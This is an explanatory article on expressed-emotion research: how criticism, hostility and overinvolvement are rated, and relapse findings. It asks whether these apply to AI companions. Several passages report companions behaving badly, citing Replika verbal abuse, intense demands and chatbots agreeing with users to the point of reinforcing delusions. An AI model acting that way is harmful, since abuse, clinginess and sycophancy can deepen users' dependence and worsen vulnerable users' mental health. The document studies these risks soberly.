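# Conversational climate and cumulative harm in long-term use of AI companions

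## What is expressed emotion, and why compare a chatbot with a family?

In psychiatry, expressed emotion means the attitudes that a relative shows when talking about a family member with a mental illness, chiefly criticism, hostility and emotional overinvolvement (excessive worry, self-sacrifice or intrusion). Research on it grew out of studies of men leaving London mental hospitals in the 1950s, and researchers have mainly studied whether the tone of a home predicts who relapses. Their work raises the more general question of whether ordinary remarks, none of them alarming alone, can increase a person's risk when heard for months.

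The same question now arises about AI companions. An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing personal relationship. Companies sell Replika and Character.AI for this purpose, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts too if somebody uses it that way. JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, saw no meaningful policy distinction between "AI companions" and chatbots that people happen to use for companionship. Its report *AI Chatbots* (2026) attributes the risks to the underlying language models and to design features, whatever label the product carries.

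In February 2026, 4% of US adults, or roughly ten million people, said they ever use chatbots for companionship, and 10% said they ever use them for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The two groups can overlap, so their shares should not be added together, and the figures don't show how many people continue for months. The survey covered 5,119 adults, about half of whom use chatbots at all, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues report in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Other estimates vary widely. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) cites a range from 2% to 24%.

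Suppose a companion greets its user every evening with some version of "You were gone so long, I worried all day." The greeting is harmless and even sweet the first time, but it may not be after two hundred evenings. A single-turn test, which is a safety test that scores one model reply to one prompt, would almost certainly pass it. Such a test cannot measure the conversational climate, which is the recurring tone and stance of a conversation partner over weeks or months. Dohnány and colleagues have a related worry about short simulated conversations, since some real exchanges with chatbots run for days and give new behaviour more time to emerge.

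### The London discharge studies

In the 1950s, as the first antipsychotic drugs came into use, more long-stay patients were leaving mental hospitals, and nobody knew much about what became of them. George Brown, a sociologist at the Medical Research Council's social psychiatry unit in London, investigated this with two colleagues in *Post-Hospital Adjustment of Chronic Mental Patients* (Brown, Carstairs and Topping, 1958). They identified 240 men who had left seven hospitals in or near London between 1949 and 1956 after stays of at least two years, and obtained information on 229. They usually interviewed whoever ran the household, typically a mother, wife or sibling, sometimes a landlady. They counted a discharge as a failure if the man went back to hospital for more than a month within the year.

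About a third of the men failed by this standard. Among those with schizophrenia the share varied a great deal with where they lived:

| Where the man lived | Men with schizophrenia | Back in hospital within a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostel | 13 | 7 (54%) |
| With his wife | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| With his parents | 86 | 31 (36%) |
| With siblings or other kin | 24 | 4 (17%) |
| Lodgings | 18 | 0 |

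In the original counts, hostels had the highest failure rate, and men who lived with a brother or sister did fairly well. Men in lodgings, most of them solitary, did best. Later accounts tend to simplify this to a contrast between families and everywhere else. For instance, Mazza, Formica and colleagues (2022), in *High Expressed Emotion (HEE), Assessed Using the Five-Minute Speech Sample (FMSS)*, write that patients who returned to their families worsened more often than patients who went to other public settings.

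In *Experiences of Discharged Chronic Schizophrenic Patients in Various Types of Living Group*, a fuller analysis of the same men, Brown considered whether the difference arose because the sickest men had gone home to their parents. Hospitals had graded each man at discharge as recovered, relieved or not improved. Among the "relieved" men, 30% of those who lived with parents went back to hospital, against 7% of those who lived with siblings or in lodgings. So the difference remained among men with the same grade, though the grades were a crude measure of illness. Illness may explain much of what happened to the men in hostels, since nearly half of them had left hospital "not improved".

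Brown also looked at how much time mothers and sons spent together, which bears more directly on the effect of repeated exposure. When both were at home all day, 55% of the sons returned to hospital. When either went out to work, 16% did. Sons who could hold a job were probably less ill to begin with, but the gap remained among those without one. In that group, 4 of 15 returned to hospital if the mother worked, and 22 of 40 if she did not. The numbers are small, and Brown allowed that constant contact might have worn down the mother's tolerance as well as worsened the son's behaviour.

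In these studies, informants described hostile relations with parents far more often for the men who returned to hospital, but overprotective relations more often for the men who stayed out. Many of those men lived in childlike dependence and had no job, though Brown's team thought that a good number could have worked. A devoted parent may have kept a son out of hospital but made him less independent, which a count of readmissions does not measure. Outcomes for married men also differed by diagnosis. Of the men with schizophrenia who lived with their wives, 7 of 14 stayed out of hospital, compared with 16 of 17 married men with other diagnoses. Close ties were not associated with relapse for everyone, which matters for a comparison with chatbot users, most of whom do not have schizophrenia.

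Brown's group next turned from the kind of household to the way its members behaved. *Influence of Family Life on the Course of Schizophrenic Disorders* (Brown, Birley and Wing, 1972) looked back on a study from ten years earlier in which researchers saw patients shortly before discharge and interviewed their relatives at home. Patients who returned to highly emotionally involved relatives relapsed more often, even after the researchers took account of how disturbed the patients had been at discharge. The 1972 paper also raises the possibility of a cumulative effect, in which a tense home might make relapse more likely when some critical change occurs. On this view, the climate leaves a person less able to cope with such a change, and the harm need not grow steadily with each remark.

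Patients with schizophrenia also did badly in surroundings with too little stimulation, so the same paper cautions against treating these findings as a case for solitude. Its authors thought that a structured, neutrally stimulating environment suited patients who remained disabled by their illness.

### Criticism, hostility, overinvolvement and warmth

"High emotional involvement" is vague and hard to measure, so over the 1960s the London researchers broke it down. *Measuring emotions* (Antić, 2026), a history of the field, traces how they settled on five components: criticism, hostility, emotional overinvolvement, warmth and positive remarks. In an invented example, a researcher visits a woman whose brother, Daniel, has recently come home from hospital, and asks her how things have been.

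If she answers, "He has the television on until four in the morning and I can't stand it," she has made a critical comment, which is a remark that expresses dislike or disapproval of something the patient does, through its words or its tone. Hostility is criticism of the patient as a person, or outright rejection, such as "He's useless, he always was, and the house is nicer when he's not in it." Emotional overinvolvement covers excessive worry, self-sacrifice, overprotection and intrusion, as in "I've given up seeing my friends. I phone him every hour to check that he's eaten." Warmth is sympathy, interest and affection, as in "He's had a rotten year and he still asks about my day. I like having him around." Positive remarks are praise, such as "He's a better cook than I am."

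Warmth and overinvolvement are easy to confuse and often occur in the same person, as when a fond relative smothers a patient. *Differential correlates of criticism versus emotional overinvolvement towards patients with schizophrenia* describes warmth as usually going with less criticism but more overinvolvement. Researchers classify a relative as high in expressed emotion when the relative's rating passes a set cut-off on criticism, hostility or overinvolvement. Warmth and praise do not count towards this classification, and the rating requires trained people and a fixed procedure. The same paper studies patients in halfway houses as well as patients with their families, so researchers have applied the concept beyond blood relatives and spouses.

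None of Daniel's sister's remarks, except perhaps the hostile one, would shock a visitor much. Brown meant to capture remarks like these. A popular theory in the mid-twentieth century blamed schizophrenia on deeply disturbed, "schizophrenogenic" mothers, but Brown, as Antić recounts, wanted to study what was "ordinary" and "commonplace" in families, and asked about the course of an illness rather than its origin. Antić doubts that Brown broke with that theory as completely as Brown claimed. In her reading, later researchers still judged Western parents harshly and sometimes went back to looking for the origins of schizophrenia in family life. Relatives noticed this and objected.

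### Relapse and the odds ratio

Relapse is the return or marked worsening of symptoms after a period of recovery, but studies define it differently. The 1958 study used readmission to hospital, which depends partly on how much a household will put up with. One man in the study went back because his brother-in-law sent him. The six studies that Mazza and colleagues pooled used four measures, ranging from a hospital stay with particular symptoms to a clinician's judgement that the patient had got worse or needed more medication.

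Researchers usually report the link between a home's climate and relapse as an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. In the London figures, 31 of the men with schizophrenia who lived with parents went back to hospital and 55 did not, so their odds were 31/55, or 0.56. Among those with siblings or in lodgings, the odds were 4/38, or 0.11. The odds ratio is therefore about 5.4, where 1 would mean no difference. The risks of relapse were 36% and 10%, so relapse was a little under 4 times as likely in the first group, not 5.4 times. When an outcome is common, the odds ratio is always further from 1 than the ratio of risks.

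Mazza and colleagues found an odds ratio for relapse of 2.09 for patients whose relatives rated high in expressed emotion, based on six small studies with 297 patients in all. If 30 of every 100 patients relapsed in homes with low ratings, that ratio would mean about 47 of every 100 relapsed in homes with high ratings. The difference is sizeable, but it is an association, and a patient's illness can also worsen the mood at home.

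### What the comparison claims

Comparing a chatbot with a family in this way implies that a sustained tone can be a risk factor for the person who lives with it, and that an AI companion can produce such a tone. Together these claims form a hypothesis, and each has its own weakness.

The family research supports the idea that sustained tone matters, but mainly for people with a serious mental illness who share a home with the speaker. It also explains little. Antić reports that the anthropologist Janis Jenkins and the psychiatrist Marvin Karno called expressed emotion a "prediction without meaning", because researchers had shown that it was associated with relapse without giving enough thought to what the ratings meant in different cultures. This gap matters more when the research is applied to chatbots, because whether they can do the same harm depends on how the harm occurs. If criticism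 does damage because it comes from someone whose good opinion a patient needs, a companion could only do the same to a user who has come to need its good opinion. A chatbot would be harmless in this respect if the damage comes from the strain of living together.

There is some evidence that a companion can supply the tone. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers two analyses of posts by Replika users. One reports verbal abuse among the harms users encountered, and the other describes Replika expressing intense needs and demands, which sounds more like intrusion than concern. Forum posts can't be used to estimate how common any of this is. Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's responses influenced users' ratings of their own mood, which suggests that tone has at least a short-term effect.

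But a companion differs from a relative in ways that could invalidate the comparison. Raters of expressed emotion listen to a relative talking *about* the patient to an interviewer, while a companion talks *to* the user, so the same scale may not fit both. Dohnány and colleagues point out that a user who dislikes a chatbot's manner can give it new instructions or start a fresh conversation, which a man living with his mother in 1956 could not do. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, and Dohnány and colleagues draw a parallel with *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. If that is the main danger, the harm comes from too little disagreement, and such a companion would score very well on a scale designed to detect criticism. Overinvolvement looks like a more promising part of the analogy than criticism.

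Illness may also drive companion use, rather than the other way round. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, which gathers the experiences of Korean psychiatrists, one respondent had noticed that patients talked to ChatGPT more whenever they relapsed. This is a single clinician's observation, but it raises the same problem of separating cause from effect that family researchers face.

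Nobody seems to have tested the hypothesis directly. A search in December 2026, with one query each in arXiv, PubMed and the open web, found no study that had applied an expressed-emotion instrument to a chatbot, though so few queries could have missed a study that used different vocabulary. The nearest work, *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), codes transcripts of people talking with AI companions for relational risks, including emotional dependence and a willingness to let the AI judge whether one's feelings are justified. It also captures some of the companion's effects on users. Nine transcripts, an eighth of the total, showed "emotional contagion", which includes users saying the AI makes them nervous or tearful. However, the paper does not rate the companion for criticism, hostility or overinvolvement.

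*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) comes closer, because it labels Replika's own replies. The researchers set up Replika accounts in boyfriend or girlfriend mode for a set of simulated users and ran the conversations through a general classifier with 28 emotion categories. The most frequent label for Replika's replies was curiosity, followed by caring. But "caring" could describe either of two things that family researchers carefully separate, such as Daniel's sister enjoying his company and her phoning him every hour.

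## How do researchers rate the emotional climate of a home?

Family researchers use recorded interviews to tell affection from intrusion. An interviewer gets a relative to talk about the patient, and a trained rater then counts some kinds of remark and judges others from the whole conversation. The standard method takes hours per relative, so researchers have developed several shorter methods, which don't always give the same results.

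### The Camberwell Family Interview

The standard method is the Camberwell Family Interview. The interviewer talks to the patient's closest relatives, usually parents or a spouse, without the patient present, and interviews each parent separately. Hooley and Parker (2006), in *Measuring Expressed Emotion*, write that a good interview feels more like a conversation. Over one to two hours, the interviewer asks how the illness began and what symptoms the relative noticed in the months before the latest crisis. The interviewer also asks about tension and irritability in the household, chores, and how everyone spends the day.

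Gregg, Calam and colleagues (2021), in *Expressed Emotion and Attributions in Parents With Schizophrenia*, set out the scoring, which they kept unchanged when they adapted the interview for parents of young children:

| Scale | How the rater scores it | What makes a relative "high" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criticism | Counts critical comments | 6 or more |
| Hostility | 0 to 3, from the whole interview: 1 for criticism of the person in general, 2 for rejection, 3 for both | Any hostility |
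| Overinvolvement | 0 to 5, from the whole interview | 3 or more |
| Warmth | 0 to 5, from the whole interview | Does not count |
| Positive remarks | Counts them | Does not count |

With these cut-offs, a relative who makes five sharp complaints can rate low, while one who makes a single rejecting remark rates high. The cut-off of six comes from research on relapse in schizophrenia.

Ordinary families can receive high ratings. Gregg and colleagues interviewed 20 parents without serious mental illness as a comparison group, and 7 of them received high ratings. Parents with several children had to talk about the child they found most challenging, which probably raised the figure.

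Raters need the recording because a transcript leaves out tone of voice. According to *Using Machine Learning Analyses of Speech to Classify Levels of Expressed Emotion* (Weintraub, Posta and colleagues, 2021), a remark counts as critical only if the speaker directs it at the patient, says something like "I don't like it when…", and changes tone while saying it. Warmth also depends on the voice. *Automatic detection of expressed emotion from Five-Minute Speech Samples* (Mirheidari, Bittar and colleagues, 2024) describes how raters scored British mothers talking about their five-year-old twins. The raters listened for tone, sympathy and spontaneity, as when one mother described a song her daughter had made up in the garden. They did not treat positive comments or stock endearments as evidence of warmth by themselves. A mother who said "She's alright" and added little to support it was rated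 2 out of 5 for warmth.

Learning to do this takes 40 to 80 hours of formal training, and each interview then takes two to three hours to code. Trained raters can agree closely. In the study by Gregg and colleagues, a rater trained by one of the interview's developers averaged 0.94 against expert ratings (1 is perfect agreement). Clinical experience does not replace the training. Hooley and Parker cite a 1994 study in which psychiatrists who knew about expressed emotion did no better than chance at identifying which of their patients' relatives had rated high.

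### Five minutes of speech

Magaña, Goldstein and colleagues (1986) introduced a much shorter alternative, the Five-Minute Speech Sample, in *A brief method for assessing expressed emotion in relatives of psychiatric patients*. The relative talks without interruption for five minutes about what kind of person the patient is and how the two of them get along. Scoring takes about 20 minutes. Training takes about 16 hours, according to McGill University's *Five-Minute Speech Sample (FMSS)*. Raters do not score hostility or warmth.

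The threshold for criticism is far lower than in the long interview. A negative opening statement, a bad relationship or a single critical comment is enough for a high rating. *Parental Expressed Emotion Criticism Relates to Everyday Perceptions of Social Threat* gives "She drives me crazy" as an example of a critical comment. Milder dissatisfaction, such as "It bothers me that she…", results in only a borderline rating. Published accounts differ on whether a comment must sound critical to count. Weintraub and colleagues require both negative content and a change in the voice, while *Parental Expressed Emotion and Behavioural Outcomes in Autistic Children and Adolescents* accepts either content or tone.

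In the five-minute version, unlike the Camberwell interview, many positive remarks can count towards overinvolvement. Budiono, Kantono and colleagues (2021) describe the rule more fully in *Psychoeducation Improved Illness Perception and Expressed Emotion of Family Caregivers*. Self-sacrificing or overprotective behaviour is enough for a high rating, and so is an emotional display during the recording. Five or more positive remarks count as excessive praise, but this leads to a high rating only if the speaker also gives excessive detail about the past or states a positive attitude.

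Weintraub and colleagues, however, list five or more positive comments as sufficient. The manual should show which rule is correct, but McGill University notes that only people with authorised training may use it. Ana Magaña-Amato, who helped invent the method, rated the samples for Weintraub's team, so their wording may be shorthand for the same rule. The difference would matter a great deal for a chatbot that flatters its users.

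Suppose Daniel's sister, from the earlier invented example, gives a speech sample. Under the published rules, a rater might score it like this:

| What she says | Score |
| --- | --- |
| "Daniel's my little brother, and he's a kind man." | Positive opening statement |
| "We get on well, mostly." | Positive relationship |
| "He's funny. He's so patient with my kids." | Two positive remarks |
| "I'd rather he wasn't up half the night." | Dissatisfaction: borderline critical |
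| "He's generous. He's clever. He cooks better than I do." | Three more positive remarks, which reaches five |
| "I love him more than anything." | Statement of positive attitude; with the praise, high overinvolvement |
| "But it makes me furious that he won't pick up his phone." (Her voice rises.) | Critical comment: high criticism |

She rates high on both criticism and overinvolvement, although her speech is mostly affectionate. If she had stopped after talking about his cooking, she would have been borderline on criticism, and her overinvolvement rating would have depended on which account of the praise rule the rater followed. In the Camberwell interview, she would still be five critical comments short of the cut-off, but she would have about another hour to speak and could make more.

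Despite the low threshold, the short method misses many relatives whom the long interview rates high. In the original study, which Hooley and Parker summarise, it identified 15 of 23 such relatives and correctly rated 15 of the 17 low relatives as low. In a Japanese study, it identified only 4 of 13 high relatives. The method misses them partly because the coding instructions tell raters to choose the lower rating when in doubt. When another Japanese team counted borderline relatives of patients with schizophrenia as high, the share of high relatives correctly identified rose from 54% to 92%, but the share of low relatives correctly identified fell from 65% to 52%.

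Overinvolvement can also be hard to rate consistently. *Expressed Emotion in Adolescent Suicidal Ideation* cites agreement figures for a version of the speech sample designed for parents of preschool children. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, raters reached 0.73 to 0.79 on most dimensions but only 0.19 on overinvolvement. Weintraub and colleagues give 0.80 for overinvolvement under the original rules, so the problem may lie with the adapted version. Raters might have similar trouble agreeing on whether a chatbot is overinvolved.

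### Asking the relative, or the patient

Questionnaires don't require a rater. In the Family Questionnaire, relatives describe themselves on a four-point scale. In *Study on psychoeducation enhancing results of adherence in patients with schizophrenia (SPERA-S)*, Petretto, Preti and colleagues (2013) treat a score of 24 or more on the questionnaire's criticism subscale, or 28 or more on its overinvolvement subscale, as high. They note that scores on the questionnaire are related to Camberwell ratings.

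People can be poor judges of their own criticism, though. In Jill Hooley and John Teasdale's 1989 study of depressed patients, spouses rated how critical they were of the patient. Their ratings had zero correlation with the number of critical comments they made in the Camberwell interview.

Asking the patients worked better. Hooley and Teasdale had them rate, on a ten-point scale, how critical their spouse was of them. This question is the perceived-criticism measure, and the version in *Family in Crisis* asks about the past month. Patients' answers correlated 0.51 with their spouse's overall rating in the interview, but only 0.27 with the spouse's criticism. Yet the answers predicted relapse well: over nine months, no patient who gave a score below 2 relapsed, and every patient who gave 6 or more did. The scores were unrelated to how depressed the patients were at the time, so low mood does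 not easily explain the result.

The question does not work equally well for all patients. Among 360 patients with bipolar disorder, how upset they said criticism made them predicted their symptoms a year later, but the amount of criticism they reported did not. Hooley and Parker also describe a study in Egypt in which some patients did not want to judge their caregivers with "mere numbers" and a simplified version of the scale showed no link with relapse.

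A patient may interpret a relative's comments quite differently from a rater. Chien, Chan and Chan (2014), in *Testing the Psychometric Properties of a Chinese Version*, point out that one patient may take such comments as love and another as coercion. They add that strong emotional involvement is normal in India, where a carer who shows little of it seems uncaring. A rater who applied a single standard of overinvolvement across cultures could easily misjudge a family there.

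### Can talk about a patient stand in for life with the patient?

Neither the Camberwell interview nor the speech sample records what the relative says to the patient at breakfast. Gregg and colleagues state the assumption behind the method plainly, which is that the way parents talk about a relative indicates how they treat that relative from day to day. Five minutes of speech, or at most two hours, therefore stands in for months of home life. (Chat logs would remove the need for this assumption, since they contain what the companion said to the user.)

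There is decent evidence that these ratings reflect how relatives behave. Hooley and Parker cite studies in which relatives with high Camberwell ratings also behaved more negatively when researchers watched them with the patient. *Maternal assessments of family climate in mother-child dyads* reports robust associations between the speech sample and parents' observed behaviour with their children, though it endorses the method only for Western cultures.

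But a relative may also soften their criticism in front of the researcher. Weintraub and colleagues noticed that some critical parents used tentative words such as "maybe", and suggest that this could make them seem less angry, though the parents may simply have had mixed feelings. Timing is another problem, because the Camberwell interviewer asks about the months before a crisis, which are unlikely to have been typical.

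A single short sample is also noisy. Hooley and Parker describe a study of adolescents with psychotic disorders whose relatives gave one speech sample at admission and another at discharge. Neither rating predicted relapse by itself, but the two combined did over two years, especially when the researchers counted relatives with borderline ratings as high. This suggests that measuring a lasting climate takes more than one sample.

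Patients and relatives respond to each other's negativity, so even a perfectly accurate rating would not describe the relative alone. Hooley and Parker therefore regard expressed emotion as a measure of the relationship. They consider it unresolved how much a high rating reflects the relative and how much it reflects the patient or the wider family.

### Teaching a computer to do the rating

Several teams have tried automation because training and coding are expensive. Weintraub and colleagues used speech samples from 123 parents of young people with mood disorders. They used software to calculate what share of each parent's words fell into categories such as anger words or hesitations, then trained a statistical model to predict the human ratings from those shares. The last column below gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common rating.

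| Rating (high or low) | Model's accuracy | Always guessing the commoner rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall expressed emotion | 75% | 56% |
| Criticism | 76% | 63% |
| Overinvolvement | 77% | 68% |
| Warmth | 82% | 82% |

Accuracy was highest for warmth, but the model added nothing there. The other figures may be too high because the team had too few parents to set some aside for a final test. The model linked overinvolvement to greater use of positive words, such as "love" and "nice", but not of anxious ones.

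A larger study, *Machine learning approach to measurement of criticism* (2021), used transcripts from 298 mothers of adults with schizophrenia. Its program would score a highly critical mother higher than a less critical one about 76% of the time.

Neither program analyzed the sound of the speech. Mirheidari and colleagues added sound, using 52 recordings of mothers, each split into one sample per twin. They sorted warmth into low, moderate and high. Their best fully automatic system had an F1 score of 64.7%, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Sound alone scored 64.3%, and text from human transcripts scored 60.4%. In a typical run with sound alone, the program classified 67 of the 104 samples correctly, compared with the 48 it would have got right by labeling every sample "low". The tapes were more than 20 years old and in poor condition, and the speech-recognition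 software had a word error rate of 57%. Only 11 samples showed high warmth, so the results could easily change with more data.

Researchers at King's College London have built a similar tool for negative expressed emotion. In Inspire the Mind's *We Need to Talk About Expressed Emotion*, one of them puts its accuracy at 60 to 65%, below the roughly 70% she considers usual for such tools. She illustrates the difficulty of the task with a parent who calls a child "a right little madam". The remark sounds harsh on its own, but the parent was laughing and had just called the child lovely and funny.

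The human ratings that these programs learn from have faults too. In *Automating coding of maternal expressed emotion to predict adolescent psychopathology*, Mirheidari (2023) warns that human raters' scoring drifts over time and that raters have unconscious biases. He planned to build a negativity detector and check whether it worked equally well across social classes and regions, using region as a proxy for accent.

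Large language models should handle context better than word counts do. The closest recent test concerns autism. In *Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models*, Prescott, Kommineni and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose models code children's speech using an established clinical scheme. The models assessed verbal exchange well but were less good at identifying atypical speech. An audit of the errors showed that they still had trouble applying the coding criteria and interpreting ambiguous speech, both of which are necessary for rating overinvolvement.

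## Does a critical or overinvolved home predict relapse?

People with schizophrenia relapse about twice as often when their relatives rate high in expressed emotion as when their relatives rate low. Researchers have found this pattern in many countries since the early 1970s. But the evidence is better for criticism than for overinvolvement, which is the part that looked most like an AI companion's behaviour.

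### The London studies of 1972 and 1976

In a 1972 paper, Brown, Birley and Wing reported a new study of 101 patients with schizophrenia. They interviewed relatives around the time the patient entered hospital, then followed the patients for nine months after discharge. Of the patients who went home to relatives with high ratings, 58% relapsed, compared with 16% of the others.

Christine Vaughn and Julian Leff repeated the study in *The influence of family and social factors on the course of psychiatric illness* (1976). Among 37 patients with schizophrenia, 48% of those in high-rated homes relapsed, compared with 6% of those in low-rated homes. Vaughn and Leff had lowered the cut-off for criticism from seven comments to six after seeing that six separated the groups better. With a cut-off of seven, the rates were 50% and 12%.

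Choosing a threshold this way tends to exaggerate a result, since the best cut-off for one set of patients partly reflects chance. It made little difference here, because the low group was so small that 6% meant one relapse and 12% meant two. Six comments then became the standard criterion, though, and only new samples could test it fairly. *Expressed emotion across cultures* (2003), a review article for clinicians, includes results from California and Australia, which are shown here with the London figures:

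| Study | Relapsed, high-rated homes | Relapsed, low-rated homes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| London, 1972 | 58% | 16% |
| London, 1976 | 48% | 6% |
| California | 56% | 17% |
| Australia | 59% | 36% |

The gap is narrowest in Australia because over a third of the patients in low-rated homes also relapsed. The Californian families were harsher overall than the London ones. Only 33% rated low, compared with 52% in London, and more were hostile.

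### Hours of contact

Vaughn and Leff also combined their patients with Brown's, which gave them 128 people with schizophrenia. They divided the high-rated homes by whether the patient spent more or less than 35 hours a week in face-to-face contact with the relative, and divided all the patients by whether they took antipsychotic medication. The percentages are the share who relapsed within nine months:

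| Relative's rating and weekly contact | On medication | Not on medication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low, any amount of contact | 12% | 15% |
| High, under 35 hours | 15% | 42% |
| High, over 35 hours | 53% | 92% |

This table is the closest the family research comes to measuring a dose of expressed emotion. Among patients whose relatives were rated high in expressed emotion, those with more contact relapsed more often, whether or not they took medication. Patients who took medication and saw little of a critical relative did about as well as those in low-rated homes.

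The smallest groups had only about a dozen patients, however, and nobody assigned patients to medication or to long days at home. As with Brown's mothers and sons, the patients who spent the most time at home may have been the most ill. The table also splits patients only at five hours of contact a day, so it can't show whether risk rises steadily with contact or jumps at some point. Cumulative exposure means how much of a given kind of talk a person has received, but the table measures only hours of contact. Two patients who each had 40 hours of contact could have heard very different numbers of critical remarks.

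A much larger analysis, *The predictive utility of expressed emotion in schizophrenia* (Bebbington and Kuipers, 1994), combined 25 studies with 1,346 patients and had the original data for 17 of the studies. It found that more contact with relatives increased the risk of relapse in high-rated homes but lowered it in low-rated ones. The Australian figures fit this pattern. Among patients with more than 35 hours of contact, 68% relapsed in high-rated homes and 12% in low-rated ones, compared with 36% in low-rated homes overall.

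A calm relative's company may protect a patient, or patients who are doing well may be easier to spend time with. In either case, hours of contact alone are a poor measure of exposure. If the pattern carried over to AI companions, a study that recorded only hours of use would mix users harmed by more time with users helped by it, and the two effects could cancel out.

In their larger pool, Bebbington and Kuipers also found that medication and expressed emotion were independently related to relapse. They concluded that a family's rating should not affect whether a doctor prescribes medication. This corrects the impression, which the London table could easily give, that medication hardly matters in a calm home.

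### The pooled results

*Expressed emotion across cultures* reports that 50% of the 705 patients in high-rated homes in Bebbington and Kuipers's pool relapsed, compared with 21% of the 641 in low-rated homes. The difference between the groups is large, but it is much less useful for predicting whether one person will relapse. Half the patients in high-rated homes did not relapse, and more than a quarter of all relapses occurred in low-rated homes.

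In a 1998 meta-analysis summarised in the same review, Ron Butzlaff and Jill Hooley pooled 27 studies of schizophrenia and concluded that expressed emotion was a significant and robust predictor of relapse. The association was strongest among patients with long-standing illness.

The most detailed synthesis is *The predictive power of expressed emotion and its components in relapse* (2021), by Ma, Chan and colleagues. They found 33 studies that followed patients forward in time, with 2,284 patients in 21 countries, and could pool 30 of the studies. They left out treatment trials because treatment might have changed the home or the outcome. The table below shows their main results. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data.

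| Comparison | Studies | Patients | Odds ratio for relapse | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High against low rating, all studies | 30 | 1,853 | 3.74 | 2.75 to 5.09 |
| Relapse within 12 months | 20 | 1,237 | 4.90 | 3.46 to 6.94 |
| Relapse after 12 months | 10 | 616 | 2.09 | 1.40 to 3.13 |
| More against less criticism | 10 | 717 | 2.22 | 1.16 to 4.26 |
| More against less warmth | 2 | 116 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.85 |

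About 44% of the patients in these studies relapsed, and about half had a relative with a high rating. With those totals, an odds ratio of 3.74 implies that roughly 59% relapsed in high-rated homes and 28% in low-rated ones, about twice the risk. This agrees with *Caregiving processes and expressed emotion in psychosis, a cross-cultural, meta-analytic review* (O'Driscoll, Sener and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 34 studies and found relapse 95% more likely in high-rated homes. The two numbers look very different mainly because 3.74 is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of risks when relapse is common. The reviews draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

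The overall association is robust. When Ma and colleagues removed one study at a time, the odds ratio stayed between 3.60 and 3.96. It was 3.21 without six extreme results, and 3.28 after correcting for small studies that might be missing from the literature. It was lower, at 2.73, in studies where at least 80% of the relatives were parents.

None of these checks addresses confounding, in which something else, such as a more severe illness, affects both the home and the chance of relapse. Ma and colleagues pooled unadjusted odds ratios because the studies had adjusted for different things. About three quarters of the reports did not explicitly assess other influences on relapse.

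If harm accumulated steadily, one might expect the gap between the two kinds of home to widen with time, but the association is weaker after twelve months. However, the early and late figures come from different sets of studies, because Ma and colleagues used only the longest follow-up from each. A rating made around the time of admission may also no longer describe the home two years later, because the patient or the relative may have changed. And some patients in calm homes eventually relapse for other reasons. Ma and colleagues suggest that changes over time in expressed emotion and other risks may explain the difference. Testing whether harm accumulates would require repeated ratings of the same homes.

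### Criticism, overinvolvement and warmth taken separately

Ma and colleagues found that criticism was the only harmful component significantly associated with relapse; hostility and overinvolvement were not. The link with criticism is fragile. When they removed two studies with a high risk of bias, the odds ratio fell from 2.22 to 1.82, with an interval of 0.94 to 3.52. That interval includes 1, so the remaining studies are compatible with criticism having no effect.

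The overall rating predicts relapse better than any of its harmful parts, and one possible reason is the choice of comparison group. When researchers compare more critical relatives with less critical ones, the less critical group can still include people who are hostile or overinvolved, which would narrow the difference in relapse. The analysis of criticism also covers a third as many studies as the overall analysis, so the two figures come from different sets of patients.

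The composite rating counts a relative as high for either criticism or overinvolvement, although the evidence linking criticism to relapse is stronger. A mother who makes eight critical comments about her son rates high, and so does a mother who makes none but gives up her job to watch over her son. The odds ratio of 3.74 comes from a mixture of both kinds of relative. In the 14 studies that gave a breakdown, on average 47% of relatives were high in criticism and 36% in overinvolvement.

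A companion that was clingy and intrusive but never critical could therefore rate "high" on the scale, but that rating wouldn't show that it carried a relapse risk similar to the one in the pooled studies. Researchers who apply the scale to chatbots would need to report criticism and overinvolvement separately.

A non-significant result doesn't show that overinvolvement is harmless. Raters sometimes disagree when rating it, and cultures differ in what they consider excessive, so studies may underestimate its effect. It could also do harm that a study of relapse wouldn't detect, like the dependence of many men in Brown's first study who stayed out of hospital. If a companion made its user similarly dependent, the user's friendships or confidence might suffer long before any illness appeared, if any ever did.

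By contrast, patients with warmer relatives had about a third of the odds of relapse of patients with less warm relatives. This estimate comes from two studies with 116 patients in total, so it may not hold up. Warm relatives also tend to be less critical, so some of the apparent protection may come from the absence of criticism. *Expressed emotion across cultures* reports that both warmth and positive comments predicted a good outcome, and criticises most studies for failing to treat them as protective. If warmth does protect patients, a warm companion might benefit some users, and a safety test that measured only harmful talk would miss this benefit.

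### Other illnesses, and carers who are not relatives

Most people who use AI companions do not have schizophrenia, so evidence from other conditions matters, especially depression, which is far more common. Vaughn and Leff's 1976 study also followed 30 patients with what they called depressive neurosis, most of whom lived with a husband or wife. These patients relapsed at much lower levels of criticism than those with schizophrenia. Among patients whose relative made at least about two critical comments, 67% relapsed, compared with 22% of the rest. Thirty patients are too few to establish a threshold, but the result suggests that the amount of criticism a person can tolerate depends on the illness.

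Butzlaff and Hooley found larger average effects of expressed emotion for mood and eating disorders than for schizophrenia, the condition for which researchers had developed the measure. *Expressed emotion and treatment outcome in higher levels of care* (2022) describes caregivers' expressed emotion as a predictor of worse outcomes for adolescents in outpatient treatment for eating disorders. Researchers have studied its effect less in adolescents who need more intensive care.

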